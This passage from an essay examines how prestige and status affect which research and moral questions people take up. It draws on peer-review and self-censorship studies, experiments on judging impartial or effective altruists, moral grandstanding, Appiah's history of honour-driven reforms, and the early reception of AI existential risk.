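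The study's stronger claim, that prestige helps ideas spread, comes from a simulation. In it, an idea passes along each hiring link with a fixed probability, which represents the idea's quality. Good ideas spread widely from most universities, while weak ones spread far only if they began at a prestigious one. Morgan and colleagues assumed that good ideas are equally likely to begin anywhere. The simulation shows how this hiring network could affect an idea's spread, but they did not track real ideas of equal quality from different universities to see which spread further.

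### Judging answers and voicing them

The effect of prestige is easier to measure once the work is finished, because researchers can then show reviewers the same paper under different authors' names. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known young researcher. Reviewers who had accepted an invitation that named no author received the paper with Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither. Of those who saw Smith's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw Inoua's.

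A reviewer who found an argument hard to check could reasonably treat Smith's record as evidence that it was sound. Even so, the choice of name changed the verdict of about four reviewers in ten. Some journals hide authors' names for this reason.

The experiment also measured whether researchers would agree to review the paper at all. According to a summary in *Pandora's Box*, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody and 28.5% when it named Inoua. An eminent author is thus somewhat more likely to get a reasoned reply. But Huber and colleagues used a single paper, so the question it addressed never varied, and we can't tell from the result whether reviewers mark down an unfashionable question.

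In *Taboos and Self-Censorship Among U.S. Psychology Professors* (2024), Clark, Fjeldmark and colleagues surveyed professors about which answers they will say aloud. After interviewing 41 researchers, they listed ten conclusions that psychologists consider taboo, including that men and women differ psychologically because of evolution and that the social sciences discriminate against conservatives. Professors then rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that each conclusion was true and how reluctant they would be to share their view in a professional setting.

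For each of the ten conclusions, some respondents were certain it was true and others were certain it was false. For nine of them, professors who were more confident that the conclusion was true were also more reluctant to speak, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.50. For the tenth, that academia discriminates against Black people, professors who doubted the claim were more reluctant. If this pattern holds across the profession, psychologists will appear to agree more at conferences than they actually do, as Loury's account would predict.

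Tenured and untenured professors self-censored equally, averaging about 40. When professors imagined sharing their views openly, they rated the risk of attacks on social media at 64 and of ostracism at 55, but the risk of being fired, which is mainly what tenure protects against, at only 18. There was little support for punishing a colleague who offered a genetic or evolutionary explanation of race or gender gaps. Support averaged 15 for ostracism and 11 for shaming on social media. Professors may be overestimating how hostile their colleagues are, a case of pluralistic ignorance, but their fears may also be accurate, because a few hostile colleagues are enough to make an attack likely.

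The survey's sample and questions both have weaknesses:

- Only 470 of the 4,603 professors invited took part, about 10%. They resembled the invited group in age, gender, rank and politics, but people who feel strongly about taboos may have been more likely to reply, or too wary to.
- All of them worked at highly ranked American universities or in highly ranked psychology programmes, and they answered in late 2021, before some states passed laws that created new pressures on academics.
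- The survey told participants that the conclusions were taboo before asking how reluctant they would be to discuss them, which may have raised their answers.
- A professor who studies memory may be reluctant to discuss crime rates simply because she knows little about them.

Clark and colleagues also didn't ask whether respondents had ever avoided a research question. They did ask whether scholars should be discouraged from testing the ten conclusions, and the average answer was 23 or lower for each. The survey is therefore better evidence that respondents keep quiet about their beliefs than that too little research is done.

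### Prestige in philosophy

In the sciences, an outsider with a good result can sometimes persuade others, as Clauser eventually did. Philosophers can refute an argument, but they can't run an experiment to show that free will was a better subject for a decade's work than the moral status of fish. They also seldom agree that someone has answered a question, so the priority rule rarely applies. Credit then depends more on what other philosophers find interesting or impressive.

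Prestige might therefore matter more in philosophy than in biomedicine, but the evidence is indirect. In 2013 the sociologist Kieran Healy analysed citations in four leading philosophy journals and found that David Lewis alone had written more of the roughly 500 most cited works than all women put together. Lewis was an unusually good philosopher who wrote on many subjects, and we can't tell from citation counts how many of his citations are due to the merit of his work and how many to philosophers writing about his questions because everyone else does.

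Helen De Cruz argued in *Prestige Bias* (2018) that prestige distorts how philosophers judge quality and filters out women, philosophers of colour and people from poorer backgrounds. Her argument is mainly about which people the profession takes seriously. It bears on the choice of questions only if the people filtered out would have asked different ones, which is plausible but needs separate evidence.

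Clark and colleagues cite earlier research in which academics in the social sciences and humanities were more censorious and more censored than those in science and engineering. This fits the idea that prestige and loyalty count for more when results provide little check on claims. Clark and colleagues suggest another reason, that claims about people offend more easily.

A mistaken estimate of a question's worth can last a long time when there is no result to correct it. Suppose the 17 researchers on the neglected question are right that it matters as much as the other. In medicine they might find a treatment, which would bring them credit and attract more people. In philosophy they can only offer further arguments, and the 83 people who chose the other question will referee most of their papers and teach most of the students. But the 17 would have just as much trouble attracting anyone if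 the 83 were right and the question were minor.

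## Does taking up some moral questions cost a person social standing?

A philosopher who takes up an unfashionable question may get little credit for it. If it is a moral question, people may also wonder what she would be like as a friend. Someone who argues that a stranger's child matters as much as her own seems to reveal how she would treat her family. Psychologists have tested such reactions, usually by telling volunteers about a person's moral choice and asking what they think of that person.

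Many of these experiments concern consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* separates two attitudes within it, instrumental harm (a willingness to hurt some people in order to help more) and impartial beneficence (giving strangers' welfare the same weight as that of family and friends). Concern for animals or future people mostly calls for impartial beneficence.

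### Sacrificing one person and neglecting one's grandson

In 2016 Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett reported that people think worse of those who would kill one person to save several, and trust them with less money. In *The costs of being consequentialist* (2018), Everett, Faber and colleagues tested whether people judge those who are impartial in the same way, using four online experiments with 2,086 participants in all. In one story, a woman called Amy can save many lives by injecting her lab assistants with several substances to find out which is a vaccine, but doing so would kill people. In another, she has $500 and can either pay for her grandson's car repair or donate to a charity that provides polio vaccinations in the developing world. Participants learned what another person thought Amy should do, and then rated that person. The first experiment had no sacrifice story,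 and participants rated the woman who made the choice.

The table gives the range of effect sizes across the experiments, each measured as the gap between two average ratings in standard deviations. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. Positive numbers mean participants preferred the person who refused to kill or who put family first.

| Rating | Sacrifice stories | Family or strangers |
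|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.74 to 1.49 | −0.02 to 0.29 |
| Competence | −0.01 to 0.47 | 0.06 to 0.42 |
| Loyalty | 0.77 to 1.54 | 1.15 to 1.61 |
| As a friend | 0.77 to 1.35 | 0.39 to 0.87 |
| As a spouse | 0.60 to 1.35 | 0.54 to 0.97 |
| As a boss | 0.19 to 0.91 | 0.00 to 0.28 |
| As a political leader | −0.13 to 0.49 | −0.42 to 0.00 |

Participants rated people who would sacrifice someone worse on nearly every measure. Those who would help strangers before family mostly seemed just as moral as the others, but participants thought them much less loyal and expected them to make worse friends and spouses. Those who would help strangers first did significantly better as potential political leaders in two of the four experiments and no worse in the other two.

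The story itself accounts for part of the loyalty gap, since choosing a charity over one's grandson is disloyal to him in the ordinary sense. More surprisingly, participants in the last experiment thought the person who favoured the charity was a worse friend even though they also thought that person was more altruistic, at 5.2 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale.

Most participants would have put family first, so they may have rated people lower just because they disagreed with them. Everett and colleagues adjusted for how wrong each participant thought the consequentialist choice was, and the gaps in the loyalty, friendship and marriage ratings remained.

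Participants also played games for small sums of money. In one, they could send a partner up to 30 cents, knowing that the experimenters would double it and the partner could return some. On average, they sent about 20 cents to a partner who had refused the sacrifice and 17 to one who had accepted it. They sent an average of between 18 and 19 cents to both family-minded and impartial partners. In a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by cheating but both do better if neither cheats than if both do, 73% cooperated with a partner who had refused the sacrifice and 57% with one who had accepted it. Impartiality again made no difference to how people played, although 62% said they would have preferred the family-minded partner.

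Later work complicates both results. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets (2023), in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians*, point out that earlier experiments had used only a few sacrifice stories and hadn't tested whether details such as the harm being fatal matter. As their title indicates, the preference for people who refuse to cause harm isn't universal. The 2018 experiments hinted at this, since the difference in money sent came entirely from the vaccine story and not from the one about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. The later evidence on impartiality is more negative. *The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (2025) reports three experiments with 1,378 participants, who cooperated less with an impartial person than with a partial one because the impartial person seemed less warm. The disadvantage may therefore extend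 to dealings between strangers. Everett and colleagues had found a sign of this in the partners people said they would prefer for the prisoner's dilemma, but not in how they treated the partners they got.

### Do observers judge correctly?

Everett and colleagues call the preference against consequentialists socially rational. People want a friend who will help them move house even when someone across town needs the help more. If impartial people make less dependable friends, observers who distrust them are responding to real evidence, much like the listeners in Loury's argument who suspect a speaker.

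Observers may still get particular traits wrong. According to *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, people have judged impartial acts less moral because they infer a lack of empathy, but people who score high on impartial beneficence tend to have more empathic concern. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma* (2018) used games with real money and found that people who refuse to sacrifice someone seem more generous and trustworthy than they are. An earlier study it discusses found a similar error about trust, but the people who refused the sacrifice in that study were more cooperative in a four-person game.

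None of these games tests loyalty to friends. Everett and colleagues make the same point about their own prisoner's dilemma, in which people who refused to sacrifice anyone were no more cooperative than the rest. Treating an anonymous stranger fairly once may not predict whether someone will help a sick friend.

### Why donors get little credit for doing more good

Charity offers a more direct test, because donations reveal donors' priorities. *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism* (Caviola, Schubert and Greene, 2021) reports that the most effective charities do hundreds of times as much good as typical ones, but few donors prioritize effectiveness.

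Montealegre, Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Does maximizing good make people look bad?*, compared how people see two kinds of donor. Deliberators choose a charity by working out how much good it does for the money, while empathizers respond to the recipients' plight. Across seven studies, participants thought deliberators were less moral and less desirable as social partners than empathizers. Participants also predicted this reaction accurately. When the researchers drew attention to reputation, participants became more likely to donate to causes that aroused more empathy but did less good per dollar.

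Reputational incentives could produce the same neglect even if nobody disliked people who deliberate. *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism* (Burum, Nowak and Hoffman, 2020) argues that social rewards tend to depend on behaviour that is well defined and easy to observe. Observers can see that someone gave, but seldom how much good the gift did. They therefore praise giving, and over time donors learn or inherit a desire to give with little regard for results. Such a donor can sincerely want to help without ever thinking about her reputation.

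Suppose, for illustration, that a gift to any charity earns the donor 10 units of approval, and that observers who know the charity is unusually effective add another 5. If only one observer in ten knows, choosing an effective charity earns an average of 0.5 extra units, which would not make up for a search that takes effort worth 1 unit. If half the observers knew, the average would rise to 2.5 extra units and the search would be worthwhile.

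Burum and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments. Donors took more account of effectiveness when the money would help themselves or their families than when it would help others. That counts against the explanation that people can't handle the numbers, because they should have the same difficulty when their own welfare is at stake. But people may simply care less about strangers and so take less trouble over them. In the other experiments, people praised donors without taking account of how effective the donation was or even how much was given.

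*The Sacrifice Halo* (Nemirow, 2022), a doctoral dissertation, reports a series of experiments with less bleak results. Participants who read about a single donor gave more credit for a generous gift but not for an effective one. When they saw an effective donor and an ineffective one side by side, they praised the effective donor somewhat more. Few thought of the comparison unprompted. When asked what else the donor might have considered doing with the money, only about a quarter named any alternative, and they mentioned spending it on himself three times as often as giving it to another charity. Participants also thought less of an ineffective donor once they knew of a better option, and less still if the donor had known of it too.

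Nemirow disagrees with Burum and colleagues about whether larger gifts earn more praise. *It pays to be nice, but not really nice* reports a result between the two. In that study, 1,240 participants in seven countries judged people who gave various amounts to a stranger, and rated extremely generous givers about as highly as modestly generous ones. Perhaps greater generosity earns more credit only up to a point.

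Nemirow explains the missing reward differently, suggesting that people esteem sacrifice because it is a credible sign of a generous character. His participants gave volunteers credit for extra hours as well as for the number of families they fed. They also rated less efficient workers as less competent, but did not rate less efficient volunteers that way. On this view, effectiveness would remain a weak signal even if everyone could see it, because a person can choose a good charity without making any further sacrifice.

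### Condemning other people's selfishness

People also show what they are like by condemning others. Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Third-party punishment as a costly signal of trustworthiness*, studied people who pay to punish selfishness that did them no harm. In their model, punishing is less of a net burden for trustworthy people. Someone who will deal with the same neighbours for years, for instance, benefits both from being honest and from deterring cheats. If a good reputation outweighs the burden of punishing only for such people, observers are right to trust those who punish, just as the employer in Spence's model is right to trust a credential.

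Jordan and colleagues tested the model in economic games. According to Medical News Today's summary, punishment was a strong signal of trustworthiness when people had no other way to show it, but a weaker one when they could help someone at their own expense instead. If this carries over to public debate, questions with an identifiable wrongdoer may attract attention because they give people someone to condemn. For example, people can condemn a company for abusing its animals, but they have no one to condemn when a disease afflicts wild animals. This is only conjecture, since the games didn't test which questions people take up.

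The punishers in the model need not be aware of wanting status. Moral grandstanding is the use of moral talk to gain status, so measuring it requires finding out why people speak. In 2019 the psychologist Joshua Grubbs and his colleagues published a questionnaire on people's reasons for sharing moral and political views. It distinguishes a wish for admiration from a wish to put opponents down, which is roughly the difference between prestige and dominance. Self-reports are weak evidence of such motives, because few people like to admit them and some may not recognise them. A high score also doesn't show that a person's moral talk raises her status.

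Trying to gain status by taking a public moral stand may well fail. Law, Wylie and colleagues (2025) study virtue discounting, the tendency to be sceptical about the morals of people who do good in public. They observe that people do good in public themselves while doubting others who do the same. Observers can suspect even a speaker who has no interest in status, so their scepticism doesn't measure grandstanding.

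People may therefore be wary of being seen to do good. *Factors impacting effective altruism* (2025) cites a field study in which public donations were 25% larger than private ones, and a meta-analysis in which feeling observed made people slightly more generous. The paper's own experiment tested whether people would favour causes that improved their reputation, but participants preferred to stay anonymous.

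### From the laboratory to the agenda

These experiments show that some moral reasoning can make a person less attractive as a friend or partner. They measured ratings, donations and choices in games, not whether universities or parliaments took up or dropped a question. Applying the results to animal suffering, people in the distant future or the welfare of AI systems is therefore an inference, stronger in some cases than in others.

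The donation result of Montealegre and colleagues comes closest to evidence about agendas, because giving money to a cause is one way of taking it seriously. Participants who were thinking about their reputation shifted money towards causes that aroused more empathy. That could disadvantage fish and insects relative to dogs, even if far more fish and insects suffer. But a campaigner who describes one suffering animal may come across as warm, in which case her reputation would depend more on how she argues than on her raising the question.

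Burum and colleagues' account seems to apply best to helping future people. A donor who reduces the risk of a catastrophe two centuries from now can never show anyone the result, so observers can't reward her for choosing well. But this explains only why important questions bring no extra approval, not why anyone would avoid them.

The experiments are less informative about AI welfare. A researcher who asks whether an AI system can suffer might worry more about looking gullible than disloyal, but participants mostly judged warmth and character. Although Everett and colleagues also asked about competence, and impartial people scored slightly to moderately lower, the stories in that study were about family situations involving a grandmother's money and a lonely mother's weekend.

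The effect on agendas may also be smaller than the effect on friendships. In the 2018 experiments, impartiality hurt people's standing most as friends and spouses, little or not at all as bosses, and not at all as political leaders. Ministers and foundation directors decide many agendas, and the public rarely knows them personally. Grant panels also compare proposals side by side, as Nemirow's participants did when they gave credit for effectiveness. The loss of standing might matter more earlier, when a student tells friends or a supervisor what she would like to work on, although nobody in these experiments was making that choice.

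As with Bell's theorem, explanations other than status could account for the neglect of these questions. People may honestly believe that animals matter much less than humans, that nobody can predict how to help people in two hundred years, or that present AI systems feel nothing. To show that the risk to social standing adds to the neglect, a researcher would need to hold such beliefs fixed, for example by asking the same funders to rank causes once under their own names and once anonymously.

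How much standing a person loses also depends on the audience. In the prisoner's dilemma, participants who would have refused the sacrifice or put family first cooperated with 73% of partners who agreed with them and 55% of those who didn't. Participants who made the consequentialist choice cooperated with 81% of consequentialists and 72% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among effective altruists, calculating how much good a cause does may therefore carry no penalty, and may even be a way to show that one belongs. Members who are moved by a cause that scores badly might instead keep quiet about it.

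## If a moral view spreads because it brings status, does that count against it?

An effective altruist may win admirers with a view that would make her lose friends elsewhere. If she notices that she adopted it partly because the people around her admire it, she has to decide whether to trust it less.

### Morality as a status game

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, has long written about philosophy and AI on the online forum LessWrong. In a 2021 essay, he argued that many researchers who try to give AI systems the right goals have a mistaken picture of morality. They imagine people who suspect that their moral beliefs are wrong and want to correct them by reasoning. Dai thinks this describes moral philosophers, some of those researchers and few others. For everyone else, he prefers the account in *The Status Game*, by the journalist Will Storr, in which people gain standing by displaying virtue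 and each society largely invents the rules for what counts as virtuous.

The passage Dai quotes from Storr only weakly supports the idea that spreading through status counts against a moral view. Storr mentions a study of 11,672 organ donations in the United States, of which only 31 were anonymous. But a woman who gives her brother a kidney can't do so anonymously, however little she cares about praise. Storr also points out how much moral codes vary. The Malagasy of Madagascar, for instance, forbid people to eat a blind hen. This variation suggests that many codes contain errors or mere conventions, but it doesn't show that every moral view is wrong, since medical beliefs have varied just as much and some of them were true.

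Dai also worries about status games that spiral out of control. Richard Ngo, a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, similarly writes that a group's morality can become more extreme than most of its members, or even any of them, would like. As an invented example, suppose everyone in a community thinks that decent people give away 10% of their income, and each person gives 12% to win respect for giving more than their neighbours. Nobody stands out, because they have all done the same. If their children grow up thinking that decency requires 12% and compete in the same way, they will give 14%, and the tenth generation will give 30%. Giving stops rising only when people would rather keep the extra money than gain more respect. The result may be good if the money goes to a useful charity, but the same competition could also produce longer fasts or harsher punishments for heretics.

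People rarely discuss any of this. Dai thinks this is because someone who admits that she opposes cruelty partly because it makes her look good loses some of the credit for opposing it. He suspects that the silence may be impossible to fix. He has wondered whether a community could make it prestigious to reason openly about status, though that would be another status game.

He connects the problem to AI because a system that faithfully did what people wanted might make the problem permanent. People could ask such a system to make them more moral, and partly mean that they want fewer doubts about what they already believe.

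A critic replied to Dai that "status" works like a magic word that can explain anything. It can explain why a woman gives away half her income (she wants admiration) and why she gives away nothing (she wants to fit in with her friends). To be testable, the claim that morality is mostly a status game has to rule something out. If it is true, people who join a group with different standards should usually change their views, and should express their old ones less often when their answers aren't anonymous. The experiments on charitable giving found that thinking about reputation can change which causes people choose, but this is far from showing that most moral belief depends on status.

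### Careful scepticism as a status game

One commenter told Wei Dai that moral philosophers and effective altruists are playing the same game as everyone else, in a tribe that awards status differently, and Dai agreed. *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, describes the forum LessWrong as a place where people compete at careful, sceptical inquiry and gain status by showing that others weren't careful enough. Many of Dai's early posts did this to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder. Dai believes that the community has nevertheless "lucked into the One True Form of Moral Progress", but he concedes that its game must look as absurd as any other to outsiders.

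Ngo replied that careful philosophy is only one route to moral progress. Nobody can foresee how everyone else will react to an action, so a robust rule such as "don't kill people" often works better than a detailed plan, even if we can't fully explain why. He also argued that intellectuals have been more likely than other people to commit fervently to all-encompassing ideologies such as communism. He therefore considered philosophy about as important as politics that works well enough to protect free speech, and as emotional health, which he thinks makes people less driven by fear and status. He also found it plausible that LessWrong's influence on AI risk had done more harm than good, partly because its warnings had inspired some very ambitious people to start their own AI projects.

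Dai agreed that this was plausible, but he blamed insufficiently careful thinking and a rival status game in which people gain status for heroically saving the world. He said he had warned Yudkowsky years earlier that a plan to build the first advanced AI and make it safe would probably backfire.

This defence makes the claim hard to test, because if every failure by philosophers shows that they weren't careful enough, no failure can count against careful philosophy. Ngo made a similar complaint, suggesting that "careful thinking" had come to mean whatever Dai credited for his own success. Dai called this fair, but said he didn't know how to improve the other ingredients. Ngo's position has a similar weakness, because it is easiest to see in hindsight which rules of thumb are robust, and obedience to one's king and church once seemed to be one of them.

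They also disagreed about whether people should try to care less about status. Dai doubted that they could, and thought it might do harm if many succeeded, because concern for status is "a major pillar" of how morality works and helps hold society together. If he is right, the motive that leads people to adopt dubious views also leads them to keep promises that nobody could enforce. A community would then do better to discourage particular kinds of display than to discourage concern for status altogether.

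### What moral displays tell other people

Tosi and Warmke (2016), in *Moral Grandstanding*, argue that the vast majority of grandstanding is bad, but allow that there may be exceptions. *Grandstanding*, Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of their later book, explains that a grandstander may want to look morally exceptional or simply decent. Suppose a university is discussing a professor's experiments on fish. One colleague calls them regrettable, the next calls them cruel, and a third says that anyone who has ever worked with him should resign. Tosi and Warmke call this escalation ramping up. Colleagues who add only that they agree are piling on, and someone who turns the colour of the laboratory's logo into a moral issue is trumping up.

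Tosi and Warmke think moral grandstanding makes people cynical about moral claims and pushes groups apart. They also think that if people express outrage at everything, listeners can no longer use it to tell which things are outrageous. These objections concern grandstanding's effect on debate, and a grandstander's moral claim may still be true. *Moral Grandstanding* uses standard ideas from social psychology to explain how grandstanders behave, but doesn't measure how much damage they do.

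In *Virtue signalling is virtuous* (2021), the philosopher Neil Levy argued that moral displays carry evidence about how many people hold a view and how confident they are. A listener who can't settle a moral question alone can reasonably take account of what others think, so even someone who joins in after many others have said the same thing gives her some evidence.

How much she learns depends on what people would have said anyway. Suppose a practice is as likely to be wrong as acceptable, and ten people have each judged it separately, with a 60% chance of being right. Those who think it wrong always condemn it. Those who think it acceptable condemn it anyway, for the sake of appearances, with probability *q*. Each condemnation then multiplies the odds that the practice is wrong by

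(0.6 + 0.4*q*) / (0.4 + 0.6*q*).

If all ten condemn the practice, the listener should conclude the following:

| Chance that someone who finds it acceptable condemns it anyway | Probability that it is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 98% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 90% | 55% |

Levy's argument works well in the first row, but the display provides almost no evidence in the last row, as Tosi and Warmke would expect. Neither side has measured *q* in real debates, and it probably varies a lot with the subject and audience.

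In *What's Wrong With Virtue Signaling?*, Fanciullo and Hill object to Levy on different grounds. They argue that virtue signalling helps public debate only to the extent that it is a case of a more general practice they call norm signalling. For example, a resident who tells newcomers that nobody here drops litter informs them about the local standard without presenting herself as better than they are. Fanciullo and Hill seem right about where the benefit comes from, but many people might not bother to speak up about a standard if it did nothing for their reputation. Removing the self-promotion would then remove much of the information too.

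Dissent is more informative in the example. A person who defends the practice must really think it acceptable, since nobody there gains by pretending to. If *q* is 90%, one such defence cancels about 19 condemnations. Dissent is less informative in a community that admires people for disagreeing, because some of them will defend the practice whatever they think of it. Levy (2023), in *Intellectual Virtue Signaling*, thinks people who advertise their intellectual virtues to gain status are far more likely to do harm than people who advertise their morals, since they distract attention from real experts and give contrarian opinions too much prominence. He suggests that one warning sign is quickly offering opinions on a wide range of fashionable topics without relevant expertise. That is a fair worry about a forum whose members gain status by finding mistakes in other people's reasoning. Their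 criticisms are most useful where readers can check them, as with a proof, but Dai applies the same habits to questions about values, where readers mostly can't.

### From origin to error

The genetic fallacy is concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. A student may become a vegetarian to impress someone he fancies, and it may still be wrong to eat meat. He may also find good reasons for being one afterwards.

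A debunking argument is more careful. The philosopher Guy Kahane analysed the evolutionary version in 2011, and the same form works for status:

1. People hold a moral view because it brings them status.
2. The process that gave them the view would have done so whether or not the view was true.
3. They have no independent reason to hold it.
4. So they aren't justified in holding it.

If the argument succeeds, it puts believers back where they would be if they had never formed an opinion, but it doesn't show that the view is false. The second premise also needs evidence, because some status processes do respond to the truth. Mathematicians gain prestige by proving theorems, and a student who believes a theorem because admired mathematicians do is usually right, since others have checked the proof.

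It is harder to say what would make a moral view sensitive to the truth. Many philosophers think that basic moral truths could not have been otherwise, so it is unclear what it would mean to ask what people would believe if cruelty were fine. A more practical test is whether a view responds to the facts that are supposed to support it. Someone who worries about fish because of evidence that they feel pain should worry less if that evidence collapses. If her friends would still admire her concern and she would still feel it, her concern didn't depend much on the evidence. The test also applies to people who laugh at concern for fish. If no discovery about fish brains could make the subject respectable among them, their dismissal doesn't depend on the evidence either.

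An effective altruist may have picked up the view that strangers' welfare counts as much as her family's from people she admires, who would have approved of it whether or not it was true. By this argument, she should be less confident in the view if she has no other reason to hold it. But someone who thinks that family should come first has a similar problem. The experiments on impartiality suggest that his friends would trust him less if he changed his mind, even if his new view were correct. Each can use the argument against the other, so it doesn't settle whether to pay for the grandson's car repair or the polio vaccinations.

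To make progress, the two sides would have to compare reasons. Defenders of impartiality can say that a distant child's suffering is as bad as a nearby child's, while defenders of family loyalty can say that friendship and parenthood couldn't exist if people treated everyone alike. The debunker may reply that these reasons, too, appeal to people only because of status. But if he says this about every moral reason, he is a sceptic about all of ethics, and status-driven views are no worse off than the rest. Kahane raised a similar worry that evolutionary debunking arguments may undermine all evaluative beliefs.

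Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolution explains why people think they should favour their own relatives but not why they accept that everyone's good counts equally, so it gives us reason to doubt only the first belief. Status makes this asymmetry less convincing. Even if natural selection never favoured impartiality, some communities now reward people for professing it, and members who believe in it have to ask whether the reward is why it seems obvious to them.

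The argument is therefore most damaging when a person can say little for a view except that it feels right or that everyone she respects holds it, and when the view's popularity follows fashion more closely than evidence. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* applies evolutionary debunking to the question of which values AI systems should have, and ends by favouring a parliamentary approach. The general idea of such an approach is that several moral views share influence instead of one having complete control. This limits the damage if a fashionable view turns out to be wrong, but someone still has to decide which views to include.

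Dai's claim that most people's morality is a status game is itself the sort of sceptical observation that earns respect on LessWrong, as he would probably admit. That respect isn't evidence against the claim, but it would be a poor reason to believe it.

### Honour and moral reform

Status may also help spread a view that people already have good reasons to accept. In *The Honor Code* (2010), the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah studied several practices that ended long after critics had made the case against them. He found that the case against each practice changed little at the end, but its connection to honour did change.

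British law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, and churches condemned it, but a gentleman who refused a challenge risked disgrace. The Duke of Wellington fought a duel in 1829 while prime minister. Within a few decades the custom had almost vanished in Britain. Appiah argues that it declined because newspapers exposed duellists to public ridicule and because men of lower rank had begun to duel too, so that duelling no longer marked anyone as a gentleman.

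In China, families bound young girls' feet to keep them small, which deformed the feet for life but improved a girl's chances of a good marriage. The reformer Kang Youwei complained to the emperor in 1898 that the custom made foreigners laugh at China. The custom then collapsed quickly. In a survey of Ting county, south of Beijing, 99% of women born before 1890 had had their feet bound, but none of those born after 1919 had.

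Appiah's third case is the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade, which Britain banned in 1807, and then against slavery itself. Campaigners appealed to Britain's honour. Appiah also emphasises the role of British workers, who had reason to resent a system that treated manual labour as fit only for slaves.

Historians have offered other explanations for all three. Donna Andrew argued in 1980 that duelling declined because a growing middle-class culture rejected the code of honour in favour of Christian duty and equality before the law. On her account, honour lost to a rival set of values, whereas Appiah thinks the content of honour changed. For foot-binding, Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates interviewed elderly women in rural China and argued in *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017) that binding kept girls sitting at work such as spinning, and that it declined when factory-made cloth destroyed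 the value of that work. Villagers could have stopped for this reason without ever hearing what foreigners thought of China.

The political scientist Gerry Mackie offers a third explanation for the end of footbinding in China, which relies on neither honour nor factories. Parents who disliked binding still feared that a daughter with natural feet would never marry. Reform societies had their members promise not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet, so the daughters would have men to marry. Honour might have helped to recruit members, but the promises could have worked without it.

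The causes of British abolition are even more disputed. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery as its economic value declined. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it, which would mean that moral and political pressure explains more of the change. Christopher Leslie Brown's *Moral Capital* (2006) comes closest to supporting Appiah. Brown argues that losing the American colonies made opposition to slavery newly valuable to people who wanted to show that they, or Britain, were virtuous. Enslaved people themselves may also have played a large role, since their revolution in Haiti showed slaveholders elsewhere that they might face a similar revolt.

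If Appiah is even partly right, a view can spread through concern for honour and still deserve to win, so the debunking argument's third premise fails. Foot-binding caused girls pain and disability, and that was just as good a reason to oppose it before anyone was embarrassed by the custom. But Appiah chose reforms that his readers already approve of, so we can't infer from his cases how often honour favours the better view. Honour had also sustained duelling and foot-binding for centuries, and slaveholders in the American South cared about it a great deal.

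Reform through honour can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In *Cinderella's Sisters* (2005), the historian Dorothy Ko describes how campaigns against foot-binding humiliated women whose feet were already bound. For many of them, removing the bindings would not have restored their natural feet, and they lost status for having met the standard they grew up with.

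## Was AI risk ignored because raising it was embarrassing?

AI existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In 2007, according to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, most people laughed at the subject and said only "random Internet crackpots" believed in it. By 2023, the heads of leading AI companies had signed a public statement about it. Embarrassment may have kept people from taking the risk seriously until then, but AI systems also improved enormously over those years, which could explain the change just as well.

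### From Turing to the crackpots

Serious researchers raised the risk early. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, we should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines. He said it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction.

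Krueger (2023), in *Facing AI extinction*, argues that by 2012, after several decades in which waves of hype had come to nothing, most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence. They worked on narrower tasks such as driving. It is reasonable to drop a question about a technology that keeps failing to arrive. But Krueger thinks that when outsiders revived the question, researchers were too quick to call them ignorant and their worries science fiction. The field didn't ignore the subject completely. In 2009 leading researchers met at Asilomar in California to discuss whether machines might escape human control, and concluded that self-aware machines like those in films were unlikely but that other hazards were possible.

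The best-known advocates were outsiders such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, who had no university post. Many of them also believed in the Singularity, a sudden transformation of the world by self-improving machines, or hoped to upload human minds into computers. In *LessWrong on morality and logic*, the philosopher Pigliucci (2013) called "the Singularity and related ideas" borderline pseudoscience and gave this as a main reason for his lack of sympathy with LessWrong. He also found it hard to take a number of the forum's other claims seriously. He didn't mention extinction, so the remark is only indirect evidence about AI risk, but it shows that a low opinion of a subject can make someone less sympathetic to the people who discuss it. Still, most of his post is a detailed reply to Yudkowsky and Wei Dai about morality, and he thought Yudkowsky largely right.

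Andrew Ng, who had built AI systems at Google before moving to the Chinese search company Baidu, gave a different reason for leaving the question alone. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, an interview from February 2015, he compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation on Mars. Either might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, but he didn't know how anyone could work on it productively yet. He thought human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, and noted that translation programs had read far more text than any person could and still translated much worse. He could have made this objection even if the subject had carried no stigma. But the comparison became famous, and it may have embarrassed people who never heard his reasons.

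### One student's memory of Montreal

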